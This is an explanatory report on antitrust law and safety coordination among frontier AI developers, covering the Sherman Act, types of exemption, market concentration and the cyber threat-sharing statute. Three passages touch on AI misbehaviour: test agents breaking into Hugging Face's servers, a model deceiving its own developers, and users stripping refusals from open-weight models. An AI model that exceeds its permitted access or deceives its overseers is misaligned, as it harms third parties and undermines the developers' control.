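# Revisiting safety exemptions from competition law as AI markets and technology change

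## What competition law forbids and what a safety exemption does

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress rivalry between firms. Its best-known targets are cartels, in which rivals agree on a price or divide up their customers, but it covers any agreement that makes competitors compete less, including some made for safety. Rival companies may want to warn one another about an attacker, test one another's products, or hold back a product that they all think is dangerous. Legislatures and competition authorities have created exemptions for some such cases. These are legal rules that permit specified conduct competition law might otherwise forbid.

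In 2026 the subject came before Congress and the courts because of artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, compete hard. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that this competition could start a race to the bottom, in which each company neglects safety to avoid falling behind. An agreement between the companies could relieve that pressure, but a judge or a disappointed customer could see it as a cartel.

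### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, the founding US competition statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Violating it is a felony. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The section applies only where two or more parties have agreed on something, so a developer that decides alone to postpone a model does not violate it, even if its customers are worse off and a rival later makes the same choice for its own reasons.

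Taken literally, the section would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the section "cannot mean what it says" and set out the two ways courts apply it instead.

Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effects because they are so plainly anticompetitive. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to divide markets or restrict output usually get the same treatment. A defendant cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that the price was fair or the motive good. Courts normally judge other agreements under the rule of reason. They examine the particular business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Court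 traced this test to an English case of 1711 about the sale of a bakery. The seller had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area where the bakery traded. The judges upheld the promise. It deprived local customers of a possible baker, but it also made the bakery easier to sell, since a buyer would pay little for a bakery whose former owner could reopen next door.

Most US antitrust cases are decided under the rule of reason, Felstead notes, and the line between it and the per se rule is not quite fixed. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry cannot offer its product at all without some agreement between rivals. Sports leagues are the usual example of the second, since teams must agree on the size of the field before they can play. Developers defending a joint safety measure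 would probably invoke both grounds, but it is an open question whether either fits AI.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Companies and consumers can also sue for themselves, and they bring most antitrust suits.

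Private antitrust suits are expensive for defendants to lose because the U.S. Code lets a person injured in "business or property" by a violation recover treble damages (three times the proven loss) plus a reasonable attorney's fee. If ten million subscribers each lost five dollars, the total loss would be $50 million and the judgment would be $150 million, before fees. State attorneys general can recover the same threefold damages for injured residents, though the court must exclude amounts already awarded for the same injury. The federal government can also claim threefold damages when it is the injured customer.

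Plaintiffs have four years to sue, so an agreement that one administration welcomes can be challenged in court under the next. Even while the first administration is in office, its support does not prevent a subscriber from suing.

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, the makers of the Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini models. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the rate at which they improve competing products, and they seek treble damages and an injunction (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The alleged injury is that paid subscriptions lose value when models improve more slowly (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports,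 with no internal documents. They cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, as a sign that the companies knew the risk. The case is at its earliest stage, and no court had certified a class by 3 October (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### Why a safety benefit is not an excuse

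The *Professional Engineers* case concerned a rule that the National Society of Professional Engineers added to its code of ethics in 1964. The rule forbade members to give a client any price that the client could compare with another engineer's before choosing between them. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but defended the rule on safety grounds, arguing that engineers under pressure to bid low would do inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court struck down the rule without deciding whether that was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that such a finding was unnecessary.

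The Court explained that under the rule of reason, courts examine how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for a given industry. Congress settled that second question when it passed the Sherman Act, on the view that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety. The Society's safety defence confirmed that its ban on bidding restrained competition, because the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up. The Court also saw no limit to such a defence. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and an exception for dangerous products would amount to a repeal of the statute. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to seek an exemption from Congress, which had already granted them to farm cooperatives, insurers, newspapers and some setters of freight rates.

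A federal statute, the Brooks Act, required government bodies to choose engineers by a method much like the Society's, but this did not help the engineers either. The Court answered that one buyer's decision to disregard price gives sellers no right to impose that decision on every other buyer. By the same logic, a government that urges AI developers to be careful does not permit them to agree on how careful to be.

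A joint pause in AI development closely resembles the engineers' ban. Its safety benefit comes from slowing competition, so developers who explain the benefit are also describing the restraint. A dangerous model may harm people who never bought it and whom buyers' choices do not protect, which is a good reason to doubt that competition alone will make AI safe. It is a weaker legal argument, because the Court considered harm to "the public at large" and still told the engineers to take their case to Congress. The *Buist* complaint, as Stan points out, does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the plaintiffs do not need to show that they are if a court follows *Professional Engineers*.

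The ruling still leaves room for a good deal of safety work. The Court noted that courts have upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety where these had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public. The Society remained free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist declined to join the central part of the opinion because they wanted to keep some flexibility for the professions. For AI, the legality of a safety measure depends largely on whether it would still make models safer if developers kept competing as hard as before, as a shared test for dangerous behaviour would and a pause would not.

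Specialists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American business lobby. One respondent said that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars any weighing of safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle the legitimate cooperation that developers need now. Both can be right if "legitimate cooperation" means testing and warnings, but the two views conflict if it includes delay.

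### Five kinds of protection

People use the words "exemption" and "waiver" loosely for devices that protect companies from quite different things.

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Any claim under the laws that it covers, whoever brings it | Claims under other laws, and disputes over whether the conduct qualifies |
| Affirmative defence | A judgment against a company that proves the stated conditions | The lawsuit itself, with its costs and delay |
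| Safe harbour | A full inquiry into an agreement that meets the conditions | Suits by anyone whom the safe harbour does not bind |
| Reduced damages | The trebling of damages | Suits, injunctions and damages for the actual loss |
| Agency guidance | In practice, most action by the agency that issued it | Suits by private plaintiffs and states, and a change of mind at the agency |

A full exemption takes conduct outside the antitrust laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for companies that exchange warnings about cyber threats (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The wording of an exemption matters because one that covers only federal antitrust law may leave a state free to sue under its own.

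A company that relies on an affirmative defence has to prove that it met the conditions, such as acting under a plan the government had approved. It may have to go through much of a lawsuit before a judge accepts the proof. The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides this kind of defence for agreements between companies on national defence needs.

A safe harbour is a set of conditions, often including a ceiling on the parties' combined market share, under which an authority or a statute treats an agreement as lawful without a full inquiry. How much protection it gives depends on who grants it. The European Union's exemption for research agreements binds both courts and authorities, but the two US agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors contained "safety zones" that did not bind courts.

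The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US statute on joint research, is the main example of reduced damages. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs' damages to their actual loss. In the example of the ten million subscribers, the subscribers could still sue, but a defendant with this protection would owe $50 million instead of $150 million.

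Agency guidance includes general guidelines, the FTC's advisory opinions, and the Department of Justice's business review letters, in which the Department gives its view of a plan that a company has submitted. Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or states, and an agency can withdraw it, as both agencies did in December 2024 with their guidelines from 2000.

Most of the experts whom the Chamber of Commerce surveyed opposed a formal exemption for AI but saw value in guidance. That preference seems sensible for warnings and joint tests, which are probably lawful already, so the companies mainly lack reassurance. Guidance would offer little protection for a joint slowdown, because an agency letter cannot stop private parties from suing, and the developers' own subscribers brought the suit they now face over a slowdown.

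### Four levels of safety coordination

Safety coordination means any joint action by competing developers to reduce a risk from AI. Felstead lists seven forms of it, from incident reports to shared computing power. Most safety coordination falls into one of four levels of legal risk, although the details of an agreement can move it up or down.

Sharing threat information carries the least risk. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information. A warning about a weakness or a near miss does not reduce competition. The danger is that companies may also share prices, release dates or research plans, because rivals who know one another's plans find it easier to stop competing.

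In a joint test in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also let each company see what its rival was about to sell.

Common safety standards go further, because they shape what every participant offers. Developers might, for example, adopt a single test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. US law applies the rule of reason to standards organisations when they do this kind of work. But a standard can also shut out small competitors who cannot afford to meet it, and one of the Chamber of Commerce's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If the participants also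 promise not to release a model until it passes the test, the standard becomes an agreement to delay releases.

Coordinated delay, an agreement to postpone, slow or limit the training or release of models, carries the most risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, the other developers receive notice and pause similar work, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Felstead goes through the four versions of the scheme:

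- If each developer pauses by its own free choice, there is no agreement and little antitrust concern.
- If the developers sign a contract with one another to pause, they agree to curtail research and supply. A court could well treat that as a restriction of output and condemn it per se.
- If each developer signs only with a common auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, one company's failure still stops another company's output. The auditor's independence and the use of objective tests would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
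- If a law or regulation requires the pause, the developers do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The first two versions can be hard to tell apart. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might count as an agreement to restrict output.

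### What is in force for AI, and why exemptions age

No exemption written specifically for AI safety is in force. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that call for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A bill on AI security cooperation is also before Congress.

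The "existing exemptions" cited in this debate are mostly general rules, such as those for joint research in any industry, or rules borrowed from other fields, such as cybersecurity and defence. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. That is plausible for warnings and tests but much less so for a privately agreed delay, because the joint-research statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

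Borrowed rules also rest on assumptions from the time and industry they were written for. One assumption is the number of rivals, since letting two firms pool their research does little harm in a market of twenty firms but a great deal in a market of three. Another is the kind of risk. Lawmakers wrote the cybersecurity exemption with hackers in mind, and a model that deceives its own developers may or may not count as a cyber threat. A third is the kind of conduct, since a statute written for laboratories that want to work together fits poorly when they want to stop working. Partly because rules can become outdated, the Chamber of Commerce's respondent who cited *Professional Engineers* opposed a statutory exemption. The respondent feared that new technology would make its rules obsolete and preferred guidance, which agencies can amend more easily. An outdated exemption may keep protecting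 an agreement after the competitors who kept it harmless have gone, or it may fail to cover the cooperation that a new danger calls for.

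## How concentrated frontier AI is and what its systems can now do

How much an agreement between AI developers harms competition depends on how many competitors remain outside it. Revenue is probably becoming more concentrated and, less clearly, so is computing power. Users are not becoming more concentrated, and trailing developers are catching up in technical ability. Participants in the 2026 debate often assume that the market is consolidating, which is at most partly true.

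### The developers and their owners

Five companies make up most lists of frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before SpaceX bought it. The revenue and user figures below are estimates from Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, which covers large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The computing figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, and are given in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

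| Developer | Share of world revenue, first quarter 2026 | Monthly users, first quarter 2026 | Computing power used, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31.4% | 65 million | 1.19 million H100s |
| OpenAI | 29.0% | 900 million | 1.74 million H100s |
| Google | 12.1% | 750 million | 1.58 million H100s |
| Meta | 1.4% | 1 billion | 1.00 million H100s |
| SpaceXAI | 1.4% | 66 million | 0.62 million H100s |

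A different company leads each column. Anthropic earned the most with under 2% of the users because it sells mainly to professionals. Its revenue is about $33 per user per month, compared with $2.20 at OpenAI. By April, Google had caught up with OpenAI at a billion users each, and Meta had 1.2 billion, according to Counterpoint Research. OpenAI led in a survey of corporate technology chiefs by the venture capital firm a16z, with about 56% of their spending on models, though its share was falling. Computing power is spread more evenly, but the estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

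Revenue has probably become more concentrated since the spring. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue is more than the $20.7 billion that Counterpoint estimates for the world market in the first quarter. Their joint share would have stayed at 60% only if everyone else's revenue had more than doubled in six months.

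The gap between the two leaders is harder to judge because they have counted cloud sales differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, while OpenAI before 2026 counted only 20% of such sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Under OpenAI's old method, Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue would be roughly $11 billion.

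Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all of what they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers together used less than half of the world's supply, with OpenAI and Anthropic using a combined 15% to 20%. But OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started from a combined 20% and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world total kept tripling, they would be using about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and it would require either a much faster build-out or other users ceding capacity to the two companies.

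The owners of the computing power are also shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI. The table's Anthropic figures come from the prospectus for its stock exchange listing on 19 November 2026, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), except the figure for Microsoft, which comes from Fortune (2025).

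| Investor | Holding in Anthropic | Holding in OpenAI | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | $50 billion invested in February 2026 | Rents computing power to both; sells its own Nova models |
| Google | 13.4%, non-voting | – | Rents computing power to both; sells Gemini |
| Microsoft | Bought shares at the listing | 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds | Rents computing power to OpenAI; sells Copilot |
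| Nvidia | Bought shares at the listing | $30 billion invested in February 2026 | Supplies chips to much of the industry |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both of the leading developers. Developers also depend directly on one another for computing power. Google rents it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and is a customer of SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built to train Grok, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year.

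Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. The stakes still change incentives. If a customer worth $100 in profit leaves Gemini for Claude and is worth the same to Anthropic, Google's shares give it a claim on $13.40 of that profit, before any rent or sales fees. Google therefore has slightly less reason to compete for the customer than an unconnected rival would. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the arrangements also let them see its prices and terms on their platforms.

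### Two markets, two answers

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. A monopolist has 100% of the market, so the market's HHI is 100², or 10,000. A market with ten equal firms has an HHI of 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

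Before anyone can calculate the index, somebody has to decide which firms are in the market. A narrow definition would take only closed models from US frontier developers. A closed model stays on its maker's servers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. Four companies fit: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. (Meta earns almost nothing from its models and gives some of them away. Microsoft's own laboratory appears much less advanced, in the judgment of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.) The four had 73.9% of world revenue in Counterpoint's figures, so each share has to be divided by 0.739. The results are 42.49%, 39.24%, 16.37% and 1.89%, and

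42.49² + 39.24² + 16.37² + 1.89² ≈ 3,617.

A wide market definition includes every company that Counterpoint lists. Among them are the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, a group that includes the main publishers of open-weight models. Under this definition, the revenue shares need no adjustment, and their squares add up to about 2,075. Repeating the calculations with shares of users instead of revenue gives a much wider range of results.

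| Market | HHI by revenue | HHI by users |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from the four US developers | 3,617 | 4,354 |
| All listed companies, including the Chinese ones | 2,075 | 1,605 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value. By revenue, the narrow market is as concentrated as one with 2.8 equal-sized firms, and the wide market as one with 4.8. By users, the range is 2.3 to 6.2 firms.

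Frontier AI is highly concentrated by revenue under either market definition. The Chinese companies earn under 12% of the revenue, so adding them alone to the four US developers lowers the index only to 2,763. The rest of the fall comes from adding Microsoft and the smaller firms. But the Chinese companies have about a quarter of the users, and when shares are measured by users, the wide market's index falls below the 1,800 line.

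These numbers are rough. The growth rates that The Straits Times reports for Anthropic imply first-quarter revenue of just under $5 billion, while the share Counterpoint gives it implies $6.5 billion. Using the lower figure would reduce the wide index to about 1,900. Accounting for the ownership ties would raise the index, since it treats every company as independent. If Microsoft and OpenAI counted as one firm, the wide index would be 2,492.

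A more basic problem is that a company running a free open-weight model on its own machines may show up in neither column. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, even without winning market share themselves. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its first closed model at the frontier, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. A developer thinking of doubling its prices has to consider how many customers would settle for a model like Muse Spark Open.

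Authorities choose between market definitions by asking whether a single company controlling the whole narrow group could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5%, or whether too many customers would leave. The answer probably differs by customer. A shop that wants a chatbot for its website has dozens of acceptable models. A software company whose agents work unattended for a day at a time may have three, and a defence contractor can hardly switch to a Chinese supplier. Safe harbours that cap the parties' combined market share also depend on how the market is defined.

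### Oligopoly or division of labour

Legal scholars disagree about what this structure means. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear every day, but all of them depend on layers that a few firms control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and even fewer companies dominate chips. Narechania sees features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, in the model layer because training a model is so expensive. Narechania and Sitaraman call the result an oligopoly and expect it to harm prices, innovation, national security and democracy. They also think the industry's basic organisation is stable enough to regulate now, and that open-source models are an imperfect substitute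 for other competition.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees the same partnerships as an efficient division of labour. Large platforms are good at supplying money and data centres, and independent developers are good at building models. The deals are mostly non-exclusive, so a platform cannot easily use one to shut out rivals, and they lower a barrier to entry for new developers. Barnett also distrusts predictions of permanent dominance, noting that Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived in 2007.

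The events of 2026 support each of them on a different layer of the industry. Among model developers, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in reported revenue, OpenAI responded with what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts, and Meta joined the frontier in October. This is close to Barnett's picture of shifting leadership. Barnett's point about non-exclusive deals also holds up, since OpenAI, first supplied by Microsoft, has added Amazon and Google as suppliers. Without such deals, Anthropic could hardly have become a rival to Google. In cloud computing, however, the same three companies lead as in 2024, and they now also hold large stakes in the developers.

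Barnett mainly addresses the worry that platforms will use their investments to exclude competitors. A safety exemption raises a different worry, that competitors will stop competing with one another. Non-exclusive deals do not prevent that, and may make it easier by giving the same few investors and landlords a view of several developers at once.

### What the models can do now

Developers' reasons for wanting to coordinate have changed along with the market, mostly because of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to strengthen their own defences. A wider release would have made it easier for attackers to misuse the model and for other laboratories to copy its abilities. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's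 request. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that the government went further with Mythos and a more restricted related model, Claude Fable, and put both under export controls for 18 days. Its authors are not neutral, since they developed a legislative proposal on the subject and support the bill now before Congress.

A restricted release delays misuse only while no comparable model is available elsewhere. A comparable model can come from adversarial distillation, which is the unauthorised, large-scale querying of one model to train another on its answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed such campaigns by Chinese laboratories in 2026. Just Security also reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of building its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Fable. When the copy is an open-weight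 model, the original's safeguards largely disappear. A company that runs a closed model can watch for dangerous requests and block them, but nobody can do that for a model that people run on their own computers, and users can cheaply train away its refusals.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the US lead over foreign models had also shrunk, from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. These estimates suggest that if American developers all agreed to hold back a dangerous hacking skill and nobody else slowed down, they would delay its spread by only about half a year, though that would be useful time for repairing software.

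Developers could coordinate against distillation in two ways. They could share the traces that a distillation campaign leaves, such as account details, network addresses and patterns of use, since each company sees only the part aimed at itself. Meserole testified that, because of antitrust law, the Forum's members have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and have not discussed how to counter it. Developers could also agree to limit early access to their strongest models. One company cannot do much alone, because if three developers have equally capable models and two restrict access, a copier can use the third.

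Both measures would also protect the developers' income, which makes their motives hard to judge. Open-weight models hold prices down, and distillation helps keep them good enough to do so. A joint campaign against distillation could weaken these models, which would slow the spread of hacking tools but also let the participants charge more. Sharing the traces of fraudulent accounts would probably have only a small effect on prices, but agreeing on who may buy the best models, and when, could have a large one.

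Other risks start inside the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Just Security suggests that, after this incident, companies could reasonably want the government to examine models at earlier stages as well as just before release.

The break-in happened during a test, so an agreement to delay releases would not have prevented it. A common standard for isolating agents during tests might have, and antitrust law can allow one. Earlier examination is legally harder if the companies have to agree on it, because each would be agreeing to reach the market more slowly on condition that the others did too.

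AI now also helps build AI. Models write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the research. This makes a pause more damaging to the developer that pauses, because if it stops using its best model internally, it also slows work on its next one, and a rival that carries on may pull further ahead each month. It also makes promises harder to check, because customers and competitors can see whether a company has released a model but not how much the company uses it internally. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, so an agreement that covered only releases would leave much of what developers do unrestricted.

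### What fewer rivals would mean for a safety agreement

Consolidation makes a safety agreement easier to reach and monitor. Three companies have three pairwise relationships to manage, while ten have forty-five, so a smaller group can more easily agree on a test, notice a breach and identify who committed it. The agreement also covers more of the danger, because fewer developers remain outside it who could release a model like the one its members are holding back.

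The same concentration increases the harm to competition. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on when to release their strongest models. In the first quarter of 2026, they had 72.5% of world revenue and 98% of revenue in the narrower market of closed US models. If they acted as a single firm in every respect, the HHI would rise from 2,075 to 5,357 in the world market and from 3,617 to 9,628 in the narrower one. An agreement on release dates would restrict competition much less than a merger, and the three could still compete on price, service and reliability. But they compete mostly on the timing and quality of new models, and customers who wanted something newer would have almost no alternatives.

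Developers therefore find it hard to defend such an agreement on both competition and safety grounds. If they argue that customers lose little because Chinese and open-weight models are close substitutes, then the agreement also removes little of the risk, since the dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If they argue that only they can build models this dangerous, the agreement is valuable for safety, but they concede that it covers nearly the whole market.

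The two arguments are compatible only when the dangerous ability is one that a few top models have and most customers do not need. Advanced hacking skill may be such a case. Three developers could withhold it from the public for some months while still competing for customers who want help with other work, such as spreadsheets. A general slowdown in training, by contrast, would hold back useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

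A small number of firms may also act alike without agreeing to. Each can watch the others' releases, guess how they will respond, and decide that hurrying is not worth it. Economists call this tacit coordination, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to it because there is no agreement. The restricted releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6 looked similar from outside, but each company had its own reasons, which in OpenAI's case included a government request. Tacit coordination on safety has the advantage of needing no exemption, but it is fragile because any company can abandon it without breaking a promise. Customers also have no say in it, and no court reviews it.

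There is little sign so far that the developers have stopped competing in this way. OpenAI was cutting prices in the autumn, and Meta spent heavily to catch up and then gave a model away. If two or three developers got well ahead of the rest, though, plaintiffs such as the *Buist* subscribers would find it harder to prove their case, because slower improvement could result from a secret deal or from each company's own judgment that the others were not hurrying either.

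## The US exemption for sharing cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts warnings about hackers from antitrust law, which is the closest thing in US law to an exemption for AI safety warnings. Congress passed the Act for ten years, and since late 2025 has renewed it for a few months at a time.

### From a policy statement to a statute

A company that works out how an intruder got into its network can help its competitors avoid the same attack by telling them. In the early 2010s some companies hesitated to do so, partly because lawyers had advised them that exchanging information with competitors could raise antitrust concerns. In 2011 the Obama administration proposed legislation to encourage sharing, according to the law firm Hunton. Congress had not enacted it by 10 April 2014, when the Department of Justice and the FTC issued a joint policy statement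 on the antitrust concerns.

The agencies based their answer on what the messages contain. Data about an attack are technical and very different from the current and future prices or output that competitors must not discuss. A summary on Mondaq explains that sharing such data also makes defence cheaper, which ultimately helps consumers. The agencies concluded that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Bill Baer, who ran the Department's Antitrust Division, called properly designed sharing an "antitrust no-brainer", as quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC Opine on Information Sharing* (2014).

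Companies still wanted a statute. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that month that the policy statement contained no safe harbour and no protection from liability. The 2015 Act became law 20 months later. Just Security suggests that the Act may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed, but made the law far clearer.

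Supporters of a statute for AI, such as the 2026 bill before Congress, now treat this history as their main precedent. It is good evidence that companies will ask for more than guidance, even on a question the authorities consider easy, but weaker evidence that antitrust law held back sharing. The same Act also protected companies from other kinds of lawsuit over monitoring and sharing, and exempted the information they shared from public records requests. Companies had reason to lobby for those protections whatever they thought of the antitrust risk.

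### What the exemption covers

The antitrust exemption is in section 1503(e) of title 6 of the U.S. Code, part of *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It applies to "2 or more private entities", which can be companies in any industry or non-profits such as the Frontier Model Forum. They do not have to notify the government, sign a contract or stay below a market share limit, so an engineer can call a counterpart at a rival on the day of an attack. The exemption is full and also covers state claims, because the Act defines antitrust law to include state law where it is consistent with federal law.

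The exemption covers three kinds of help:

- A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify a threat. It can be a flaw in a program, a way around a security control, a pattern of traffic that looks like probing, or an account of the damage, including what the intruder took.
- A *defensive measure* is a technique for detecting, preventing or limiting a threat, such as a filter that recognises a malicious file. Measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system do not count, so companies cannot use the exemption to plan a counterattack on a hacker's computers.
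- *Assistance* is help with preventing, investigating or limiting a threat. A company might lend its security staff to a competitor under attack.

All of these depend on the meaning of "cybersecurity threat", which is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A threat is an action on or through an information system that could lead to an unauthorised attempt to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or the information in it. The definition excludes anything that the First Amendment protects, and any action that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer licence.

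The exemption also requires that companies exchange the information or assistance to help prevent, investigate or limit a cybersecurity threat. Wanting to learn about a competitor's technology is not enough. Before sharing an indicator, the Act requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Both sides must protect what they exchange against unauthorised access, and the recipient must respect any lawful limits that the sender sets on its use.

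Some conduct stays illegal even between companies with a genuine security purpose. Under section 1507(e), nothing in the Act permits price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation or boycotts. Companies also may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. If two developers discuss a break-in and then their release dates, the exemption protects only the discussion of the break-in.

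### Three warnings between AI developers

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. But its definitions concern what happens to computer systems, and AI models run on computer systems. Whether the exemption covers a given warning depends on the facts.

#### An alert about stolen weights

Suppose intruders copy a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer tells its rivals how the intruders did it. The definitions clearly cover this. Weights are information stored on a system, and copying them without permission breaches their confidentiality. The developer can share the flaw the intruders used, their method, and a description of what they took. It makes no legal difference that they took an AI model rather than, say, a credit card database.

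The developer has to be careful how it describes the model, because a full account of an unreleased model's abilities would tell competitors what the developer is about to sell. An indicator includes only information "necessary to describe or identify" the problem, and the Act does not protect exchanges of future competitive plans. A warning that the stolen model is good at finding software flaws would probably qualify, because other companies need to prepare for that, but the planned launch date would not.

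#### Account data that reveal distillation

Adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, is a harder case. Developers could compare account details, patterns of use and hashed prompts, according to a list that Just Security cites from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and comparing hashes lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers typed.

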